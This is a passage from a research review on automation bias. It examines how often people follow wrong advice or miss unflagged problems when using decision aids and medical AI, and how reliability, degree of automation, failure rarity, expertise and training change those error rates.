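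Low motivation may also have raised these rates. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for about 15 minutes and excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Some less obvious inattention probably remained. Since a 50-cent bonus reduced overreliance in the mazes, people responsible for a patient or an aircraft may check more carefully than these rates suggest.

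But other features of the experiments could make the rates lower than they would be among professionals. The AI was wrong often enough for people to become suspicious, and they had nothing else to do while they answered. Pilots and nurses have other duties and use aids that rarely fail. Because some differences could raise the rate and others could lower it, the rate among crowd workers can't safely be used as an upper or lower limit for professionals.

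Direct comparisons of professionals and online workers give mixed results. In *AI Knows Best?*, Prolific workers were wrong more often than professional tutors when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI, so the tutors' advantage seems to lie in how they handled bad advice. But that advantage was not significant when the AI gave only its reasoning. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues found the tendency to stick with a first answer in all ten datasets. About 30% of the judgements it covered came from people assessing skin lesions or colonoscopy images, including experienced specialists. Rosbach and colleagues report that general practitioners in a study of cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate, so professionals can give advice much more weight than the typical 30%.

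These experiments are useful mainly because they have large groups, random assignment and an unaided baseline, which research on professionals often lacks. This makes them good for comparing designs, for instance to decide which kind of explanation to test on radiologists. They are much weaker for estimating how likely people are to follow wrong advice. Wrong advice raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points in the ten pooled datasets and by 41 points in the meal experiment with immediate advice, and the use of crowd workers does not explain that difference.

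## Do errors rise when the aid is more reliable or does more of the work?

An analyst choosing among such different rates can consider how often the aid is right and how much of the work it does. Increasing either may make people worse at handling the aid's failures, because they have less reason to check it and less practice at doing the task themselves.

### People check a reliable aid less

May and colleagues (1993) found that people working on several tasks at once caught fewer of the automation's failures as its reliability rose. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) and Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found the same pattern. Telling people how reliable the automation is may not change this. Bagheri and Jamieson told some participants how often the automation detected real problems and how often it correctly stayed silent, but this did not improve performance, according to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect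 Automation* (2024).

Overall reliability predicts either error only crudely, because an aid's alerts can be much less trustworthy than its silence. The hospital software that checked 1,000 orders classified 94.9% of them correctly. But only 18 of its 67 alerts were true (27%), while it was right not to flag 931 of the other 933 orders (99.8%). A doctor who knew these figures would have good reason to question an alert and almost none to question an order the software hadn't flagged.

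Schuler pooled experiments in which people did a second task alongside the one the aid helped with. For each 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the share of alarms people followed without checking rose by about 7 points (a slope of 0.74). For each 10-point rise in the share of the aid's silences that were correct, the share of silences people accepted without checking rose by about 9 points (0.89).

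These slopes give a rough estimate of how the error rates change. People who follow an alarm without checking it can't tell whether it is true, so they will follow true and false alarms equally often. If the share of true alarms rises from 70% to 80%, the commission error rate should therefore rise by about 7 points too. The increase could be larger if the people who still check also read the evidence less carefully, or smaller in jobs where people rarely find out whether an alarm was true. In Schuler's experiment, participants adjusted their behaviour using feedback after every trial, which few workplaces provide.

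### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better, significantly worse or about the same with the aid. A line fitted through the scores crossed from worse to better at 70% reliability, which suggests that aids below that level tend to do more harm than good.

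There are conflicting estimates of the uncertainty around that threshold. *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), gives a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. The threshold has also been quoted with a standard error of 14 points, which would make the interval about 43% to 97%. The 14 may be the width of the narrower interval, mislabelled as a standard error.

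Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. They estimated that an aid neither helps nor hurts at 65% reliability, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks that required multitasking. By contrast, an aid that was right 67% of the time helped a great deal in a visual search experiment where people had no other task. The threshold may therefore reflect a few demanding simulations more than aids in general.

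There is also no reason to expect the same threshold in every job. It depends on how many errors the aid adds when it is wrong and how many it prevents when it is right:

break-even reliability = errors added when wrong ÷ (errors added when wrong + errors prevented when right)

Both quantities on the right are differences from the unaided baseline, in percentage points. This is why the break-even point was 83% for the aid that advised pilots about ice but only 38% for the computer-read heart tracings. An analyst who has both quantities for a job can calculate its break-even point instead of using a general one.

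The same aid's reliability can fall above or below the threshold, depending on which cases count. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that warns air traffic controllers about converging aircraft was accurate enough to show on the controllers' main radar display. The program's reliability was above the top of their interval when they gave it credit for not warning about pairs of aircraft that came fairly near each other but were never in conflict, and below the bottom when they gave it no such credit. Many of those pairs were probably too far apart to concern a controller, so correctly giving no warning about them showed little about the program's value.

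Wickens and Colcombe warn that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, when they would do better to ignore it. Schuler describes four experiments in which Manzey and colleagues (2014) found a related pattern using a simulated chemical plant. When participants had no way to check the alarms, most either followed nearly every alarm or ignored nearly every one. They ignored nearly all of them only when half or fewer were true.

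Following the alarms made sense for those participants, since an alarm that is true 60% of the time is more likely to be right than wrong. That reason applies less to the studies behind the 70% threshold, because Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the raw information themselves. When Manzey's participants could check the alarms, far fewer followed nearly every alarm or ignored nearly every one, except with the least reliable aids.

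### A better aid can have a worse error rate

A more reliable aid gives people fewer wrong answers to accept, so it isn't necessarily more dangerous overall, even if people are more likely to err when it is wrong. In this invented example, people handle 1,000 cases with each of two aids.

| | Aid right 80% of the time | Aid right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the aid is wrong | 200 | 50 |
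| Conditional error rate | 40% | 70% |
| Errors when the aid is wrong | 80 | 35 |
| Errors when the aid is right (2% of those cases) | 16 | 19 |
| Total errors | 96 | 54 |

Even if people accepted every one of the better aid's mistakes, they would make only 69 errors, still well below 96.

When an aid improves only slightly, a smaller rise in people's error rate on the cases it gets wrong is enough to increase total errors. If reliability rose from 80% to 85%, the aid would be wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, and total errors would increase if that error rate rose from 40% to above about 53%. Schuler's slope for alarms implies a rise to only about 44%, so total errors would still fall.

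However, the errors that remain may be more serious and harder to catch. If developers fix the mistakes that are easiest to spot, the remaining ones will tend to be hard for people too. The conditional error rate will then rise even if people check as carefully as before. Researchers comparing two versions of a real product can't separate this effect from complacency unless they also measure how often unaided people err on the cases each version gets wrong.

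### From displaying information to taking action

An aid can do more of the work by taking over later stages of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, an aid might draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through an automatic pump. An aid can also do more within a stage, for example by naming a single treatment instead of listing several for the doctor to consider.

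An aid is more automated if it handles a later stage of a task or does more of the work within a stage. These criteria only rank aids, so we can't use them to tell whether a program that makes a complete diagnosis does "more" than one that suggests a few possible treatments.

Rovira and colleagues (2007) varied both how much of the work an aid did and how reliable it was. In a simulated military task, eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Some versions of the aid organised the relevant information, and others recommended what to do. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

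Participants chose wrongly 11% of the time without the aid and 30% of the time when its advice was wrong. Errors rose most when the aid recommended a specific action and was usually right. With the less reliable aid, wrong information and wrong recommendations both increased errors. These results suggest that reliability and specific recommendations reinforce each other, because people who have learned to trust an aid are less likely to work through the options if it also recommends one.

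Other direct comparisons are less clear. In one experiment, telling pilots how to respond to ice did more harm than showing them where it was, but this was not the case in a later experiment. People made errors at similar rates with all three versions of Manzey's aid for diagnosing faults.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the designs in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. A higher degree of automation was correlated with better performance while the aid was working (0.51, from 16 experiments) and with worse performance after it failed (−0.34, from nine). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

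The effect after a failure seemed to be much stronger when experiments compared designs that analyse information with designs that choose an action. The correlation among those experiments was −0.90, but only two of them measured performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. The correlations also show only how consistently the designs kept the same order, so −0.90 could reflect a large or a small rise in errors.

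### Wrong advice and missing advice

The "failure" in that main result was a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the aid's task by hand. Onnasch and colleagues had a separate category for situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. They counted wrong advice followed and unannounced events missed as measures of it, along with questionnaires and other tests. Situation awareness had a correlation of −0.29 with the degree of automation across 11 experiments. Five of these found a loss of awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The evidence that more automation increases omission and commission errors is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

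In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied an aid that gave either incorrect advice or no advice after working correctly many times. They associate incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency.

A risk model may need two entries for missing advice, depending on whether users know the aid has failed. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software goes offline and displays a warning. The doctors know they have to check every order themselves, and their chance of missing a dangerous one depends on their skill, which may have declined through lack of practice. If the software stops checking without any warning, the doctors may take the lack of alerts as approval, and missing a dangerous order is then an omission error. The first case resembles the breakdowns behind the lumberjack effect, so an analyst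 should not use evidence from such breakdowns to estimate how often doctors follow a false alert.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2019 that they found no such trade-off in complex work settings. They doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that simpler ones don't. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model behind the trade-off and argues that researchers can simplify or extend it to answer some criticisms of its usefulness to designers. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts carry some weight because 14 of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined used students as participants.

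The results may also vary because people use the attention that automation frees in different ways. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews research on adaptive cruise control, which still requires drivers to watch the road, and highly automated driving, which lets them turn to something else. With either system, drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of their situation than drivers in full control of the car. A higher degree of automation may therefore do little harm in a control room where operators have nothing else to do, but much more in one where managers fill the time saved with extra work.

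### How much to adjust an estimate

The effect of reliability on commission errors is well enough established to justify a modest adjustment between similar jobs. Suppose people followed 50% of false alarms in an experiment where 70% of all alarms were true. For a workplace where 85% of alarms are true, Schuler's slope would add about 11 points, giving 61%. Because the slope comes from comparisons across different experiments, the analyst should put a wide range around the result and avoid applying the slope to reliabilities outside the tested range.

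The slope for silences is steeper but rarely makes much difference at work, because serious problems are usually uncommon and nearly all silences are correct even if the aid is poor at finding problems. If the hospital's software missed 4 of the 20 dangerous orders instead of 2, the share of correct silences would fall from 99.8% to 99.6%, and the predicted omission rate would change by about a fifth of a percentage point. The original omission rate may still not suit the hospital. If it came from an experiment in which the aid often missed problems, the analyst needs evidence about rarer failures.

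No similar adjustment exists for the degree of automation. The 19-point excess in Rovira's experiment is the effect of wrong advice compared with no aid, so it doesn't show how errors change when an aid recommends actions instead of displaying information. An analyst should start with an error rate from an aid that did about the same amount of work. If the only rate comes from an aid that displayed information, it can serve as a cautious lower estimate for one that recommends a specific action, particularly if the recommending aid is usually right.

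## Do laboratory rates hold when the aid fails very rarely?

Evidence about rare failures is scarce because researchers need many cases to collect it. In the experiments described so far, the aid's failure rate ranged from about 5% (one wrong diagnosis in 19 in Manzey's life-support simulation) to 50% (half the scenarios in the prescribing experiment). The table shows how many cases researchers would need, on average, to see how people respond to 50 failures.

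| Failure prevalence | Cases needed for 50 failures | Time at one minute per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 8 hours |
| 1% | 5,000 | 83 hours |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 833 hours |

Splitting the cases among more people does not reduce the total number needed. If the aid fails in 0.1% of cases, researchers could recruit 500 people to handle 100 cases each, but about 450 of them would never see it fail.

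Some aids in service fail often, though. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The aid's failure rate in most experiments is realistic enough for a program like this, but not for aids such as a cockpit fire warning, which a pilot may never see fail.

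### One failure per session

Researchers can study rare failures with fewer resources by showing each person only one. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used a 30-minute flight simulation in which people tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored automated engine controls that failed once. Among people doing all three tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. They also did worse than people who watched for engine malfunctions under manual control, so the automation probably caused some of the misses.

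People missed more late failures, but the reason is less clear. By then they had both seen the automation work for longer and been concentrating for longer. Detection also fell over time in a simple watch-keeping task, which suggests that declining attention was part of the cause. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested detection of a single failure over three sessions, which is still far less experience than people gain over years at work.

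De Waard and colleagues (1999) had 20 people use a driving simulator with an automated highway system, which controlled the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. When the system failed to respond to a merging vehicle, drivers had to take over to avoid getting dangerously close, but half of them did not. The participants rated this as the riskiest condition, so some of the drivers who made this omission error may have seen the danger and expected the automation to deal with it.

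In the 2015 experiment by Wickens and colleagues, a wrong diagnosis at the aid's first failure reduced accuracy much more than a missing one, which mainly slowed people down. This doesn't show that omission errors are the smaller problem with warning systems, because someone who expects a diagnosis will probably notice that it is missing, while nothing draws attention to an alarm that fails to sound.

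Half of the drivers did not take over when the automation failed once in the driving simulation. In the studies with repeated failures, Skitka's students missed 41% of the unannounced events, and the medical students missed 78% of the dangerous drugs that raised no alert. The single-failure rate falls between these two rates, but the tasks differ too much to show how rarity affects errors. That would require comparing first and later failures in the same task.

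### The first-failure effect

People may make more errors the first time they see the aid fail than on later failures. The best controlled evidence for this first-failure effect comes from the second life-support experiment, first reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). The aid's wrong diagnosis misled nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, and two of the 44 who had. If the earlier failure made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about one in 20, by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

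The caution that follows an early failure may fade. Only two students were misled despite an earlier failure, and both had seen 20 correct diagnoses since then, while none of the 22 students who had seen just five correct diagnoses since the failure was misled. These numbers are too small to show that caution fades, but it is a serious possibility in workplaces where months pass between failures.

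The simulation also made failures unusually easy to learn from. If a student ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red, so every student found out that the aid had been wrong. A doctor who misses a dangerous prescription that the software also missed may never hear about it, and so may be no more cautious the next time the software fails.

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened. Pilots missed 48% of first or only surprises and 29% of later ones, though the difference depended on where the event appeared.

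| Location of the event | Missed, first or only surprise | Missed, later surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

The lack of a difference inside the cockpit matters because most automated aids present their information there. Many of the outside events were obstacles, such as an aircraft on the runway, not failures of an aid.

The difference for events outside the window is also partly due to equipment. More of the pilots facing a first surprise had a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route in three dimensions and tends to hold the pilot's gaze. Pilots missed 55% of surprising outside events with this display and 33% without it. If none of the pilots facing later surprises had it, the fair comparison is between 33% for first surprises and 23% for later ones, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 27. Some probably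 did have it, so the true gap is probably larger than 10 points.

Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because the pilot has not realised that it could happen. If so, it may matter little whether an aid fails once in 1,000 cases or once in 10,000, as long as the operator has not seen it fail. Researchers could then learn about very rare failures from experiments with one failure per person. The life-support results are consistent with this, since students were no more likely to accept the first wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. But that experiment was small, and 20 cases is a short history.

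A first-failure effect would make averages over repeated failures misleading. Suppose each participant in an experiment meets six failures, and people miss 60% of first failures and 30% of later ones, which gives an average of 35%. A hospital whose software fails every day could reasonably use a figure close to 30%, but an airline whose pilots meet one failure in a career would need to use 60%, which is 25 points above the average.

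### Rare targets and rare errors by the aid

Even without an aid, people also miss rare things more often because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of these misses may have been hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back an answer.

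Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. The 125 new American baggage screeners tested in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

Miss rates from medical experiments may not hold in practice, because researchers usually include far more disease in their test sets than clinicians normally see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, they missed 12%. The hospital's workload and interruptions may account for some of the difference,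 but an analyst estimating miss rates in practice needs to include their effects too.

For someone using an aid, how rare the disease is and how rarely the aid makes errors are separate questions. In the AI group of the Swedish screening trial, about 8 in 1,000 women had a cancer that was found at screening or before the next round. The next table shows how many cancers an AI would leave unmarked among 1,000 women.

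| | AI misses half of the cancers | AI misses a tenth of the cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the women have cancer | 250 | 50 |
| 8 in 1,000 women have cancer | 4 | 0.8 |

Alberdi's mammography experiment resembled the top left cell. Routine screening with a good AI is closer to the bottom right, where unmarked cancers are about 300 times rarer. The better AI accounts for a factor of five, and the rarity of cancer accounts for a factor of more than 60. An experiment with a more accurate AI but cancer in half of the images will therefore still be far from routine conditions.

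Enrichment has a different effect on false alarms. Suppose the AI marks 90% of the women with cancer and 5% of those without it. If half of the women have cancer, about 95% of those it marks have the disease. If only 8 in 1,000 have cancer, that share falls to about 13%. Readers would therefore have good reason to trust the AI's marks in the experiment and to doubt them in the clinic.

### Experiments that vary how often AI errs

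If frequent failures make people more careful, their errors should fall as an AI gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 48 physicians and final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI they had been told was 96% accurate. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

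Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so 58% accuracy means that participants accepted its wrong answer 42% of the time. Half the participants also classified each recording before seeing the advice, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder recordings do not explain the decline. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

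Frequent failures do not necessarily make people cautious. Participants got no feedback on whether their answers were correct, and most seem not to have realised how often the AI was wrong. In experiments like this, frequent failures may lower participants' error rate less than one would expect. The results for the last block are hard to interpret, however, because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. The AI was wrong on at least one recording in ten throughout, so the experiment can't show what happens when failures are very rare.

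*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) also varied the number of errors that people saw, but it measured how much they would then bid to use the AI, which doesn't give an error rate. It cites a finding by Papenmeier and colleagues that people rated a model as less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than when it failed on tasks described as difficult. If an aid's few remaining failures involve hard cases, users may therefore become only slightly more cautious, even when they learn that it was wrong.

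### Which way are laboratory rates biased?

Rates from enriched laboratory experiments probably understate how often people make omission errors at work when the aid is reliable and the problems it looks for are rare. People who seldom see a cancer are less ready to report one, and they have less reason to look if they have never known the software to miss one.

Taib's eye-tracking experiment can illustrate how large the bias might be. Its readers missed 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 29% of the same cancers without AI. Evans and colleagues found that routine conditions multiplied the odds of a miss (misses divided by detections) by about 3.1. If the same factor applied to Taib's readers, they would miss 83% with the AI and 56% without it. The conditional error rate would rise by 22 points, but the excess over unaided reading would fall slightly, from 32 points to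 27. Nobody has tested whether the same factor applies with and without an aid, but the example shows that an experiment could badly underestimate the conditional error rate and still give a reasonable estimate of the harm the aid adds.

Other features of experiments raise omission rates. Researchers often choose cases that are hard to judge, keep people busy with extra tasks and withhold information they would have at work. Sánchez also notes that mistakes in a reading experiment have no clinical consequences, so participants may take less care. In a job where people have time to check the aid and good evidence to check it against, omission rates could therefore be lower than in experiments, even if the aid rarely fails.

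Whether laboratory rates of commission errors are too high or too low for real work depends on the aid. Warning systems that look for rare problems often produce mostly false alerts at work, even if they are accurate in experiments where those problems are made more common. Users learn to doubt the alerts, so laboratory rates of following false ones are probably too high. But a program that gives a diagnosis in every case, or a fire warning that almost never sounds falsely, may be right nearly every time the user acts on it. The user then has little reason to expect a wrong answer, so a laboratory rate averaged over many failures is probably too low, unless better evidence or higher stakes make people check more carefully at work.

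## Do expertise and training lower the error rates?

Many published error rates come from students and crowd workers, so an analyst who wants to apply one to pilots or radiologists has to decide how much to lower it. Professionals may differ from novices in their skill at the task, their time working with the aid, and their knowledge of its failures. These differences may have opposite effects on error rates. A skilled radiologist has better grounds for rejecting bad advice, but one who has seen the same software be right for years has less reason to expect an error.

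### Skill at the task

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The AI was fictional, so none of the radiologists had used it before.

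When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, so moderately experienced readers did only five points better than inexperienced ones. A hospital that compared its staff only on cases the AI gets right would see almost no difference between novices and experts.

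Even the very experienced readers were wrong on 54.5% of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. Some of those errors would have happened without the suggestion, but the experiment had no unaided group to show how many. Some wrong ratings also wouldn't change a patient's care, because the two lowest categories both mean nothing looks suspicious. The inexperienced readers were particularly likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger. Their average bias score on those mammograms was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

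Specialists had a smaller advantage in Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*. The study tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with advice that was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

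Of the radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice and 28.3% misdiagnosed neither. For the other doctors, those figures were 41.7% and 17.3%. The rest of each group misdiagnosed one, so the radiologists were wrong in about 50% of these cases and the other doctors in about 62%.

The radiologists seem to have been better at reading X-rays but no harder to mislead. They were 12 points more accurate than the other doctors when the advice was wrong, and about 15 points more accurate when it was right. Compared with right advice, wrong advice lowered the radiologists' accuracy by about 40 points and the other doctors' by about 38. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried an AI label, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy.

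Gaube and colleagues describe the 27.5% of radiologists who got both cases wrong as "susceptible". If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, about 25% would get both wrong by luck alone, so the label may not describe a distinct type of doctor whom a hospital could identify and retrain. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be in this group.

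In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The readings without AI provide the missing baseline. The software looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, and on ten of the scans it had marked something harmless. Each experience group had three readers, who made 30 judgements about these false findings.

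The least experienced readers, residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, recommended further tests for 10 of the 30 without AI and 22 with it. Board-certified radiologists went from 11 to 12, and specialist neuroradiologists from 11 to 9. All three groups had nearly the same results without AI, so the specialists' advantage did not come from making fewer errors of their own. In this experiment, unlike Gaube's, skill seems to have weakened the effect of the wrong advice itself.

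With three readers per group, one unusually sceptical neuroradiologist could account for much of that result. The residents also gained most from the AI when it was right, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Keeping the software away from residents would prevent their commission errors, but they would miss more aneurysms. Skill also can't prevent commission errors made for legal reasons. Two radiologists said that legal concerns would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it.

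*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit of skill. Twenty radiology residents chose the next step for 15 fictional breast patients, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Ten residents were early in their training, and ten were in their last years and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. When the estimates were correct, the early residents chose wrongly 23% of the time and the advanced residents 9%. When the estimates were wrong, the error rate rose to 55% for the early residents but only 11% for the advanced residents.

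The paper also gives an odds ratio of 0.09 for advanced residents following wrong AI advice. This ratio applies to the odds (errors divided by correct answers), so an analyst should not multiply an error rate by it. Multiplying 55% by 0.09 gives about 5%, half the advanced residents' actual error rate. Multiplying the rate and multiplying the odds give very different results when errors are common.

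This experiment probably overstates how much expertise helps. The residents read written descriptions of the images, so they didn't have to do the hard work of spotting the abnormality themselves. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Anyone who knows that the described findings are typically benign can easily reject a high estimate of cancer risk.

The next table compares the four experiments. The first figure in each pair is the error rate with correct advice (or, for Kim, without AI), and the second is the error rate with wrong advice. The last column is the more skilled group's error rate with wrong advice divided by the less skilled group's.

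| Experiment | Less skilled group | More skilled group | Ratio with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 20% → 80% | 18% → 55% | 0.68 |
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% → 62% | 10% → 50% | 0.80 |
| Kim and colleagues | 33% → 73% | 37% → 30% | 0.41 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 23% → 55% | 9% → 11% | 0.20 |

The ratios may vary so much because expertise helps only when the expert can see that the advice is wrong. In Gaube's experiment, whether the advice was right or wrong made a large difference for two X-rays where the abnormality was in a place doctors often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of a lung. Experts also miss abnormalities in some of these places, so expertise will protect people less if an improved aid's remaining mistakes are mostly there.

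Experts may discount good advice as well as bad. Rosbach and colleagues measured how much the pathology experts who estimated tumour cells relied on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), a total of 0.18 between the least and most experienced, although only two of the 28 experts had under five years. A drop of that size may not prevent an error. If an expert first says 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40%, cutting reliance from 0.50 to 0.32 lowers the final estimate only from 30% to about 26%, which is still above the 25% line.

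### Experts and missing alerts

These four experiments measured responses to wrong advice, so they are evidence about commission errors. The evidence that expertise reduces omission errors is weaker. Singh and colleagues (1998) found complacency in pilots as well as non-pilots. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that general aviation pilots caught fewer engine malfunctions when automation monitored the engine than when they monitored it themselves.

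Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. The controllers were equally skilled in both conditions, so being able to detect a conflict did not ensure that they would do so with the aid on.

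None of this gives a ratio between experts and novices, but two medical results allow a rough comparison. The excess omission rate was 32 percentage points for the experienced English screening readers and 29 for the medical students with the faulty prescribing software. The tasks differ greatly, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Still, these figures give no reason to assume that a missing alert harms a specialist's performance less than a student's.

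### Experience with the aid

At work, people usually gain skill at the task and experience with the aid at the same time. A radiologist with 20 years' practice may have used the same software for ten of those years and learned that it is nearly always right. The AI in Dratsch's study was fictional, so none of the readers had used it before. The very experienced readers might have had a smaller advantage with software they had used for years.

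In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This is unsurprising, because checking a reliable aid almost always turns out to be unnecessary. Practice should make people more careful only if they notice some of the aid's failures. Years of use could even weaken the skill needed to catch those failures, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors who found fewer growths when working without AI after it was introduced.

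### Teaching people about the errors

The most detailed evidence on instruction comes from Skitka's crew experiment, in which 144 students did her flying task alone or in pairs. One group was told, as usual, that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map. Another was told that they must check every directive. A third group also had to check every directive, but first learned that people tend to make omission and commission errors and how to prevent each kind.

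With the usual instruction, students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives (64%). Those who had to check followed 3.31 (55%), and those who learned about the two errors followed 2.59 (43%). Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six (31%), and the instructions made no significant difference to them, even though the third group knew to watch the gauges when the aid was silent.

Skitka's significance test overstates the evidence for the drop in commission errors. She reports an F statistic (the variation between groups divided by the variation within them) of 12.80. If instruction made no difference, a value that high would occur less than once in 50,000 experiments. But if each kind of instruction went to a third of the 96 individuals and pairs, her averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 3.8, and a value that high would occur about once in 35 experiments. The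 variation between groups alone is about 12.6, so she may have reported that number by mistake.

On the same figures, teaching people about the errors probably works better than the usual instruction (2.59 against 3.84). This gives a multiplier of 0.67 for teaching, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.9. The gap between teaching and a plain order to check (2.59 against 3.31) could easily be chance, although Skitka reports it as significant.

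Accounts also conflict on which error the teaching reduced. According to a 1998 conference abstract, omission errors fell. According to the abstract of the later journal article, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, and the full report, commission errors fell and omission errors did not. The full report is the better source to follow because it gives the numbers.

The difference between the two errors makes sense, because each directive reminds a wary person to check, but there is no reminder when the aid misses something. Yet the half of the students who saw the word "Verify" beside every directive followed just as many wrong ones as the other half. Because the word appeared beside right and wrong directives alike, it didn't show which ones to check, and students could soon learn to ignore it.

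Students heard the instructions just before the task, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The benefit may also not extend to professionals, since airline crews in a parallel experiment made no fewer errors after similar training. Pilots may already know most of what such training teaches, or that experiment may have had too few crews to detect a benefit.

### Making people answer for their decisions

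Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the other students. This seems to conflict with the earlier result for airline pilots, who made no fewer errors after a similar instruction.

The most natural explanation is that professionals already feel accountable. A pilot could lose their licence and may be in the habit of justifying decisions, so one more instruction from a researcher adds little. A student taking part for course credit has no such habit. If that is right, an analyst should not assume that a hospital will reduce errors by making its doctors accountable, since they already are. The student experiment would give the analyst reason to suspect that error rates from unaccountable participants are somewhat too high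 for professional work.

### Letting people see the aid fail

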